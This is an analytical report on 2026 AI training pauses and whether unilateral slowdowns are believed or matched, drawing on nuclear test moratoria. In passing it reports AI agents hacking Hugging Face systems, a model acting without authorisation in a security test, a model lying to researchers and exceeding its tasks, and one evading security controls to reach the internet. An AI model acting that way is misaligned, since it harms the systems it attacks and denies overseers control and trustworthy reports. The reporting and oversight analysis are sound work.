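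Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that, as of 9 October, no country was openly violating the treaty. His organisation had estimated a year earlier that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained underground tests (*ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*, 2025).

The technical case for American restraint is stronger than it was in 1958. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, while China is known to have carried out 45. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), experts said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. Several members of Congress have introduced bills to block explosive tests or require congressional approval for them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

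Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on ways to check one another's former test sites, because the treaty's short-notice inspections cannot begin until it enters into force. Without such checks, a dispute over who has already tested could threaten the moratorium. Russia says it will test only after the United States does, and American officials say they would only be matching tests that Russia and China have already held in secret.

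## AI pauses and slowdowns announced since 2023, and how they were read

The first well-known proposal to pause AI development was for everyone to stop together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model available, earlier that month. Many prominent researchers signed the letter, but none of the leading companies stopped.

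Critics suspected that some signatories wanted time to catch up. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered xAI, an AI company that would compete with OpenAI. The letter's terms made the suspicion more plausible, because a company that had not yet reached GPT-4's level could have kept training for the whole six months while OpenAI waited. But many other signatories were academics with no product to sell.

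Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a different objection. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

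By September 2026 he thought companies had to slow down. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Anthropic had also gone from trailing OpenAI in 2023 to being one of the leaders by 2026, so a slowdown by everyone would now help preserve its position. Amodei himself argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By 2026 people suspected the leading companies of wanting a pause, rather than the trailing ones they had suspected in 2023.

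### Training pauses after the summer's incidents

The first prominent act of restraint in 2026 came in April, when Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Some people read this as caution and others as advertising. Both readings are plausible, since a company that says a model is too dangerous to release widely is also telling customers how capable it is.

Pauses in training followed in the summer. During an internal OpenAI test, several models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training (work on its most advanced models) and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of the company's training, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*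 (Nolan, 2026).

About two weeks after Heath's report, Anthropic said it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model continued to treat the test as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

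Anthropic stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model may learn to earn the reward by cheating. Both companies partly blamed this stage for what their agents had done, so they had an engineering reason to stop. Halting a faulty process to repair it shows some caution, but it does not show that a company would hold back a process that was working.

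Anthropic's pause also differed from the Soviet halt of 1958 because the company disclosed it only after several weeks, so it could hardly have been trying to make a rival match it during that time. Both companies asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents, but such a review would not necessarily establish how much training had stopped.

Nolan collected several reactions. Roon, a popular commentator who many people believe is an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

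Nolan's own reading was more commercial. The two companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. They seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers to a better model.

### The appeals of September

The companies were also under pressure from their own staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in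 call echoed by rivals*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told staff the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mentioned this alongside a less noble problem, a shortage of computing power that had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

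A training pause would have freed computers for paying customers, so it might have hurt OpenAI less than outsiders assumed. But Siddiqui does not show that the shortage caused Altman's interest in a pause, and the resignations and security incidents were reason enough to discuss one.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei called for "pacing", by which he meant that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His definition excluded a halt to training or technical progress. He committed Anthropic to only one step without waiting for others. It would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which would reduce its privacy without taking time from training.

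Anthropic had already explained why it did not want to stop by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats the company's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public deliberation that was missing.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They said less about how to coordinate. Coordination might break the antitrust laws that stop competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but thought companies could begin without an exemption or new legislation.

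Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company was by then called. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argued that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an unlawful agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

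The plaintiffs objected to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to one company deciding to slow down for safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if powerful companies controlled its safety through "private self-serving agreements". If a court accepted this view, a company could lawfully slow down without government help only by acting alone, which Anthropic had said would achieve little. The plaintiffs would first have to prove that the leaders had agreed on something, and not merely expressed similar opinions on the same day.

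Politicians in Washington were reluctant to help. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers of AI, and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy". He asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt their companies. According to the theory of costly signals, asking for rules that carried this risk should have made the leaders more believable, but Trump took the apparent risk as a reason for suspicion. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, feared collusion and said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

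### OpenAI cancels a model

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

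OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. It gave up a product it wanted to sell, even as it released other models almost weekly. Unlike the restriction of Mythos Preview, this decision was poor advertising, because customers learned from it that one of OpenAI's models had lied to the company.

On the other hand, few businesses would want to pay for a model that goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI might have faced legal trouble for selling one. It could therefore have made the same decision for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a better Astra model.

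OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions this second interruption. The pause in August had also followed an incident.

Altman set out a more demanding standard before the UN Security Council in early November. He said developers should put off training a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would stay in control of it, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*. How much this would restrain OpenAI depends on who judges whether the case is strong enough.

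### Anthropic's six weeks

The announcement that most resembled a unilateral halt came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

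Some reports, including Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. But Amodei's passage about the six-week delay concerns training. Customers would normally notice a training delay only months later, when the next model arrived late.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the AI risk forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would have used up nearly half its lead.

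Amodei also promised a shorter wait at a later stage. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow over time. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

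The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that once AI was improving itself, it would need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. The waiting periods would then add only twelve weeks in total.

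Readers on LessWrong argued about whether the six-week delay had set Anthropic back at all. One, writing as Archimedes, asked whether it was "safety-washing" and suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for the next stage of their training, "as part of a natural cycle rather than a meaningful pause". In August 1958, American intelligence analysts had similarly suspected Moscow of exploiting a normal interval between tests.

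The suspicion about Anthropic is harder to settle. In 1958 other governments could compare the halt with the dates of earlier Soviet explosions. A company's schedule is mostly private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would have started training a model in November.

Another reader, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic had given up more than time, especially by moving researchers from improving its models to safety work. He thought it rational for the company to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone, if it believed its rivals would be less careful. A third reader, Jacob Young, argued that a false public claim would be very risky because an employee would probably expose it. This is a reasonable point about an outright lie, but it is less reassuring about a real delay that did little to set the company back, because employees would have nothing to expose.

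A reader named Heather A. Cam noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress met, and feared a "fake out". Lotz reported growing calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI. A company might announce a voluntary delay to persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

Amodei's other proposals count against this reading. He wanted federal law to require testing, outside evaluators and a limit on the speed of self-improvement, while leaving states free to go further. But such a law would also slow Anthropic's competitors, so asking for it does not prove that Anthropic would accept a loss that its rivals did not share.

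Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this was sometimes true and sometimes not. He added that circumstances had at other times left the company no choice, and that outsiders could not easily identify those cases. A company's good conduct shows little about its motives when it had no choice.

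On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay titled *People must remain in control of the future*. It argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should become relative to people, and it also called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. The essay shows that the two companies were saying similar things in public. It is weak evidence that OpenAI was matching Anthropic's delay, since OpenAI had already interrupted its own training for other reasons.

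The companies held back different things in 2026, and outsiders had different chances of noticing:

| Announcement | What the company held back | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier training | Two weeks | Mainly its own staff |
| Anthropic, early September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Mainly its own staff |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, with another Astra model in November | Anyone could see that it was not on sale |
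| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Staff, and outside evaluators with enough access |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Staff, and outside evaluators with enough access |

The cancelled release was the easiest to observe, but it did not stop OpenAI from training other models. The delay in pretraining came closer to slowing development but was much harder to observe.

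### How Washington and Beijing read a slowdown

American and Chinese officials disagreed about international control of AI before the companies began to talk of slowing down. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The two governments were arguing about who should make the rules, and neither offered to stop development first.

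In 2026 the Trump administration still wanted American laboratories to outpace Chinese ones, but when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit that September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised this in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline could help the two governments handle an accident, but it would not slow either country's research.

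Amodei wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he was asking China to slow down while it was already behind. RogerDearnaley's explanation of the timing would strengthen that impression. He thought American companies had become more willing to slow down partly because Chinese companies were falling further behind, as it had become harder for them to train their models on the outputs of American ones.

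Some Americans wanted a pause that would reassure Beijing. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, recommended pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and "signal seriousness to China". The United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

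Lifland thought Amodei was too hopeful about what a slowdown in one country could achieve. He thought making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

Chinese technology writers disagreed about Anthropic's delay. *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), published by the site ifanr (爱范儿), called it a clearly costly decision for a company that had raised a great deal of money in its share sale less than two weeks earlier. The article reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff, including senior team leaders, to safety work and would extend the delay if that work was not ready in January.

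InfoQ (2026), another technology site, took its Chinese headline from a user who hoped Google would crush both companies. It reported that few people supported Altman or Amodei in the replies to their posts. One user accused OpenAI of asking the whole industry to slow down so that its own models would look less bad. Another thought both companies wanted to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China.

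Those users were replying to American executives on social media, and people who do so are not a fair sample of the public in either country. Still, the comments InfoQ chose showed Chinese readers that some of the companies' own audience dismissed the slowdown as self-serving. InfoQ itself took the problem more seriously, writing that safety work might not keep up if companies kept racing, and that a company that slowed down might lose its lead. It compared Amodei's waiting period to the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in the classic Chinese novel *Journey to the West*.

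## Whether a unilateral AI pause would be believed or matched

Well before Anthropic delayed a training run, people were asking how an AI developer could prove its good intentions. In October 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory of costly signals to AI. It advised governments and companies to make pledges that they could not break without losing money, reputation or political support.

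One of CSET's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until other companies had released similar ones. CSET took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a rush. But Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, and hardly anyone noticed. The company gave up an early start in a very large market without putting pressure on its rivals.

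CSET also warned that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, and that signals sometimes confuse part of their audience. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raised the problem of "fakeability", meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal implies.

By late 2026 companies had announced several real delays, and people disagreed about unilateral pauses along roughly these lines:

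- A pause is cheap talk, or else it gives away a lead.
- A pause is believable if it is costly and open to inspection.
- A pause can work by influencing third parties, even if rivals don't believe it.
- Only reciprocal commitments are worth making.

### Cheap talk or a lost lead

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but did not think the industry should police itself.

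Investors did not treat Anthropic's later six-week delay as a serious loss. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced it. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei's essay contained other news. But if a company's value rises when it announces a delay, even an insincere company has a reason to announce one.

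Other sceptics think a company that paused would give up too much. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagined a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping alone would be a bad bet for such a company.

Whether a unilateral pause is a bad bet depends on the chance that rivals will match it. Suppose, for illustration, that things would go well 90 per cent of the time if everyone slowed down. If stopping alone would hand the lead to a rival, the company should stop only if it thinks the chance of a match is above two in three. If the company would lose only a quarter of its advantage by pausing briefly, so that the chance of success without a match fell to 75 per cent, a one-in-three chance of a match would be enough.

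Sceptics can consistently raise both objections if they apply them to different pauses. They can say that nobody will believe a pause that involves little sacrifice, and that a pause with enough sacrifice to convince people would let somebody else take the lead.

Another commenter on the post, Afterimage, did not expect Amodei to announce a mostly fake pause, because he would lose people's trust for a very minor gain. Afterimage made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. If that is right, a company's announcement of a pause would be least credible in those months, when a pause would matter most.

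### How much progress a pause gives up

METR estimates the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are largely software work, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

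If the trend continued, a developer that stopped all progress for *m* months would forgo a gain of 2 to the power of *m*/3.6:

| Length of a complete stop | Gain in task length forgone | Where the trend would have led from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 30 hours |
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 35 hours |
| Two months | 1.5 times | 40 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| Twelve months | 10 times | 272 hours |

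A six-month stop would therefore forgo about a threefold gain. This estimate is rough because the trend could change, and because a model that can handle software tasks three times as long is not three times better at everything.

Real pauses usually stop much less than all progress. Anthropic delayed pretraining but not the rest of its research, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. Its researchers could still improve existing models and look for better training methods.

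They also had AI to help them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Six weeks without pretraining would not interrupt that work, so Anthropic lost at most the 1.3-fold gain in the table from the delay itself.

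The transfer of staff may have set Anthropic back more than the delay itself. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the more than 100 people moved to safety work came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). If they stay in their new jobs after January, the slowdown will outlast the delay.

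### What outsiders can see

A training run leaves no trace comparable to the debris from a bomb exploded in the air. It uses a great deal of electricity in a building full of specialised chips, but so does running a trained model to answer customers' questions.

Any check on a pause starts with chip records. Sales and shipping documents can show how many advanced chips a developer has bought and where it installed them, and the number of chips limits how large a model it could train. The records can't show what the chips are doing, and they can miss smuggled chips or chips the developer rents from somebody else.

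Satellite photographs of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment give a rough idea of a data centre's size, and its electricity use shows whether the chips are busy. But a company that paused training would probably use the chips to serve customers or run experiments, so its electricity use might not fall.

Monitors inside the data centre could learn more by examining network traffic. During pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange results to update a single model, while a chatbot can answer each customer using a small group of chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

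An inspector could also check a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them, and the inspector would repeat a short stretch of training to see whether it led from one copy to the next. This could confirm what happened in the declared run, but it would not rule out an undeclared run elsewhere.

Some progress hardly shows up in computing records. Through small experiments alone, a researcher may find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, and every later run will benefit.

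| Activity | Signs from outside | What access inside could add | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in the air | Debris, a pressure wave and a radio pulse | Little | Very small explosions |
| Large training run | Chip purchases, buildings and power use | Computing records, network traffic and saved copies of the model | Runs at undeclared sites |
| Algorithmic advance | Usually none until a better model appears | Research notes and conversations with staff | Ideas that staff keep to themselves |
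| Internal use of a model | Usually none | Records of who used it and for what | Research disguised as other work |

A pause in pretraining is therefore much easier to check than a pause in AI progress. A more complete check reveals more about how a developer builds its models, which is the conflict between transparency and security that CSET described. That conflict would be severe between the United States and China, because foreign inspectors in a data centre could learn things useful to their own country's companies.

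### What embedded evaluators can confirm

Companies have begun to deal with this conflict by letting in outsiders who agree to keep some secrets. In September 2026 Amodei said the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down was to embed evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

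Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such arrangements. Outsiders used to test models shortly before release, which was too late to catch the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. An outsider who sees only finished models would also learn of a training pause very late.

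With enough access, evaluators could settle much of the argument over Anthropic's six-week delay. They could check that no pretraining run began in November and see what the company did with the computers instead. They could also look for the November date in plans Anthropic wrote before it decided on the delay, to see whether it had postponed a run or had never meant to start one that month.

Readers would still depend on what Anthropic let the evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

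A company should need fewer redactions to confirm a pause than to explain how fast its research is going. Competitors would learn little from a statement that no training run began before January. The reasons for the original date would be more sensitive, because they could reveal when the company expected to have its next model ready.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at those companies. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

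These are serious objections to relying on METR to restrain Anthropic. They matter less if METR only has to report whether a run took place, because that doesn't require authority over Anthropic. Anthropic could expel the evaluators during a pause, but people would notice and draw their own conclusions. The social ties are a bigger problem, especially for an audience in Beijing that has no reason to trust an American non-profit.

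OpenAI's arrangements would be less useful for checking a pause. In November, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the rules in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

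Neither Apollo nor Transluce has been assigned to confirm that training has stopped, and Transluce's assignment would end in the first quarter of a six-month pause. But Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should at least be able to tell what it did not examine.

### Who could make a rival pay

Amodei's theory of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies on third parties. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

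Mowshowitz likes this but thinks candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice to please their new employer, and other companies may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also thinks that by staying in front, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

The clearest recent case of one AI company matching another's unilateral promise involved embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Two months later OpenAI announced a narrower pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do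 anything.

OpenAI might have hired assessors anyway, because the companies had also agreed with the White House to work with outside evaluators. Even so, a rival quickly matched the visible part of a promise and then delivered less of the substance. Matching this promise also required a much smaller sacrifice than matching a pause would.

A company considering whether to match a pause would have to think about several audiences:

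| Audience | What it could make the company pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They could leave or refuse some work | They may own shares or want to stay at the frontier |
| Customers | They could buy from the company that paused | They may prefer the better model |
| Investors | They could sell or demand more caution | They profit if the company takes the lead |
| Legislators | They could impose a pause on everyone | They may fear helping China |

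Researchers look like the most promising source of pressure in the short term. They are few and hard to replace, and more than 1,100 people at the leading companies had already asked the American government for help in slowing development. Customers would be a poor source of pressure, because the company that kept training would soon have more to offer them.

Legislators could do the most, but they hear from companies on both sides. Days before the employees' letter, nearly every major technology company signed a separate letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign it. A limit on training powerful models could also restrict what developers may release openly, so some of those companies would probably oppose it.

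A government that paused AI development would need to persuade people who can influence the rival government. If China paused first, it could appeal to American voters, members of Congress and allies, who can all put pressure on a president. If the United States paused first, it would have fewer obvious ways to put pressure on Beijing. Other countries could refuse to buy Chinese AI or could help restrict China's supply of chips, but they would lose cheap technology or trade.

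Their willingness might depend on whether AI had already harmed them. AI agents that attacked hospitals or banks abroad could give distant countries a grievance of their own, as fallout from nuclear tests did. Until then, many governments may care more about getting access to AI than about who pauses.

A pause could also influence a rival directly by warning it about its own models. The Soviet halt gave Eisenhower no information about American bombs, but AI companies use similar methods, so a fault in one company's models may exist in another's. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A company that published convincing evidence of danger when it paused would give competitors a reason to stop that did not depend on trusting its motives. Anthropic's six-week delay could provide little such warning because no incident had prompted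 it.

### Stopping only if others stop

Lawfare describes careless competition in AI as a collective action problem: every laboratory would gain if all cooperated, but each thinks it is better off carrying on. Each may also believe it is more careful than the others. On this view, no laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Anthropic has given a similar reason for not stopping alone, and Chinese readers could find it in a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai.

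The case for reciprocity is strongest when leads are short. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month American pause that China ignored would use up half of a twelve-month lead and all of a six-month one. The six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

Mowshowitz thinks reasonable precautions are still possible, partly because the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as controls on chips. However, controls that make a pause safer for the United States would also make it look less friendly to China.

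Reciprocity is also difficult in practice because American companies fear antitrust law and two governments would need to agree on inspection. Checking is easier among American companies, where evaluators have already worked with several competitors during the same period. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models. METR was assessing the risks of AI agents, not checking a pause, but the exercise shows that rivals will sometimes accept the same outside evaluator.

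People who insist on reciprocal commitments still have to explain how the first one will come about. A company doesn't need a signed agreement to offer to stop if others do.

### Three possible announcements

Suppose the leading company releases a model on 1 March and plans to begin pretraining the next one on 1 August. On 2 March it announces that it will do no pretraining until 1 September. The announced pause lasts six months but delays the next run by only one, so the company would forgo at most a 1.2-fold gain in task length. If the run had been due in September, the company would forgo nothing.

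Evaluators could truthfully confirm that no pretraining had taken place, and people might still wrongly assume that planned runs had been cancelled. To correct this, the evaluators would have to publish the original training schedule. Announcing the pause would be poor evidence of good intentions, though it could embarrass a rival in the middle of a training run.

Now suppose the company stops a training run at the halfway point for six months and lets evaluators confirm this. If it also stops its other research on new capabilities, it forgoes about a threefold gain. The loss is smaller if that research continues, and the company can save a copy of the unfinished model and resume later.

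Stopping a run partway would be far more convincing, provided the run was going well and the company was not just repairing a faulty model. The evaluators would therefore need to report on the state of the run and look for other runs elsewhere.

A rival that believed a company's pause was real could still keep developing AI and take the lead. Gorbachev's halt did not persuade Reagan to stop testing, despite what the Soviet Union gave up for it. The company would need staff, legislators or evidence of danger to change the rival's decision, and six months is a long time to wait for them.

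In the last case, the company promises on 1 March to do no pretraining for six months, but says it will resume on 1 May unless its two closest competitors have also stopped. It has a run ready to start. If they refuse, it loses two months and forgoes at most a 1.5-fold gain. If they agree, all three give up about the same progress and the company keeps most of its lead.

| Announcement | Most the company would forgo if rivals carried on | How convincing | Pressure on rivals |
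|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after a release, next run due in five months | 1.2 times | Hardly at all | Some, until people learn the schedule |
| Run stopped midway for six months, with inspection | 3.2 times | Very, if the run was healthy | Strong, but rivals can take the lead |
| Dated pause that lapses after two months | 1.5 times | Moderately | Strong for two months |

Rivals seem most likely to match the dated pause. It limits the company's loss and gives critics a date on which to ask rivals for an answer. Rivals only have to believe that the company will resume work if they refuse, not that it is unselfish.

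The terms of a pause would need care, because a competitor that had just finished training could accept without losing anything, while another would have to abandon a run. It would be fairer for each company to postpone its next run by the same period, with evaluators checking everyone's earlier plans. A company that paused would also need evidence of what its rivals were doing to decide whether to resume. Without inspection, it might resume training because of a rumour, or keep waiting while a competitor trained in secret.

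If the condition covered Chinese companies, the pause would almost certainly lapse, because they would have two months to accept a kind of inspection that no government has arranged. If it covered only American companies, they could match the pause sooner, but a six-month pause would use up at least half of the lead Amodei describes. A first pause of six weeks or two months would risk less of that lead while the companies found out whether they could check one another's compliance.
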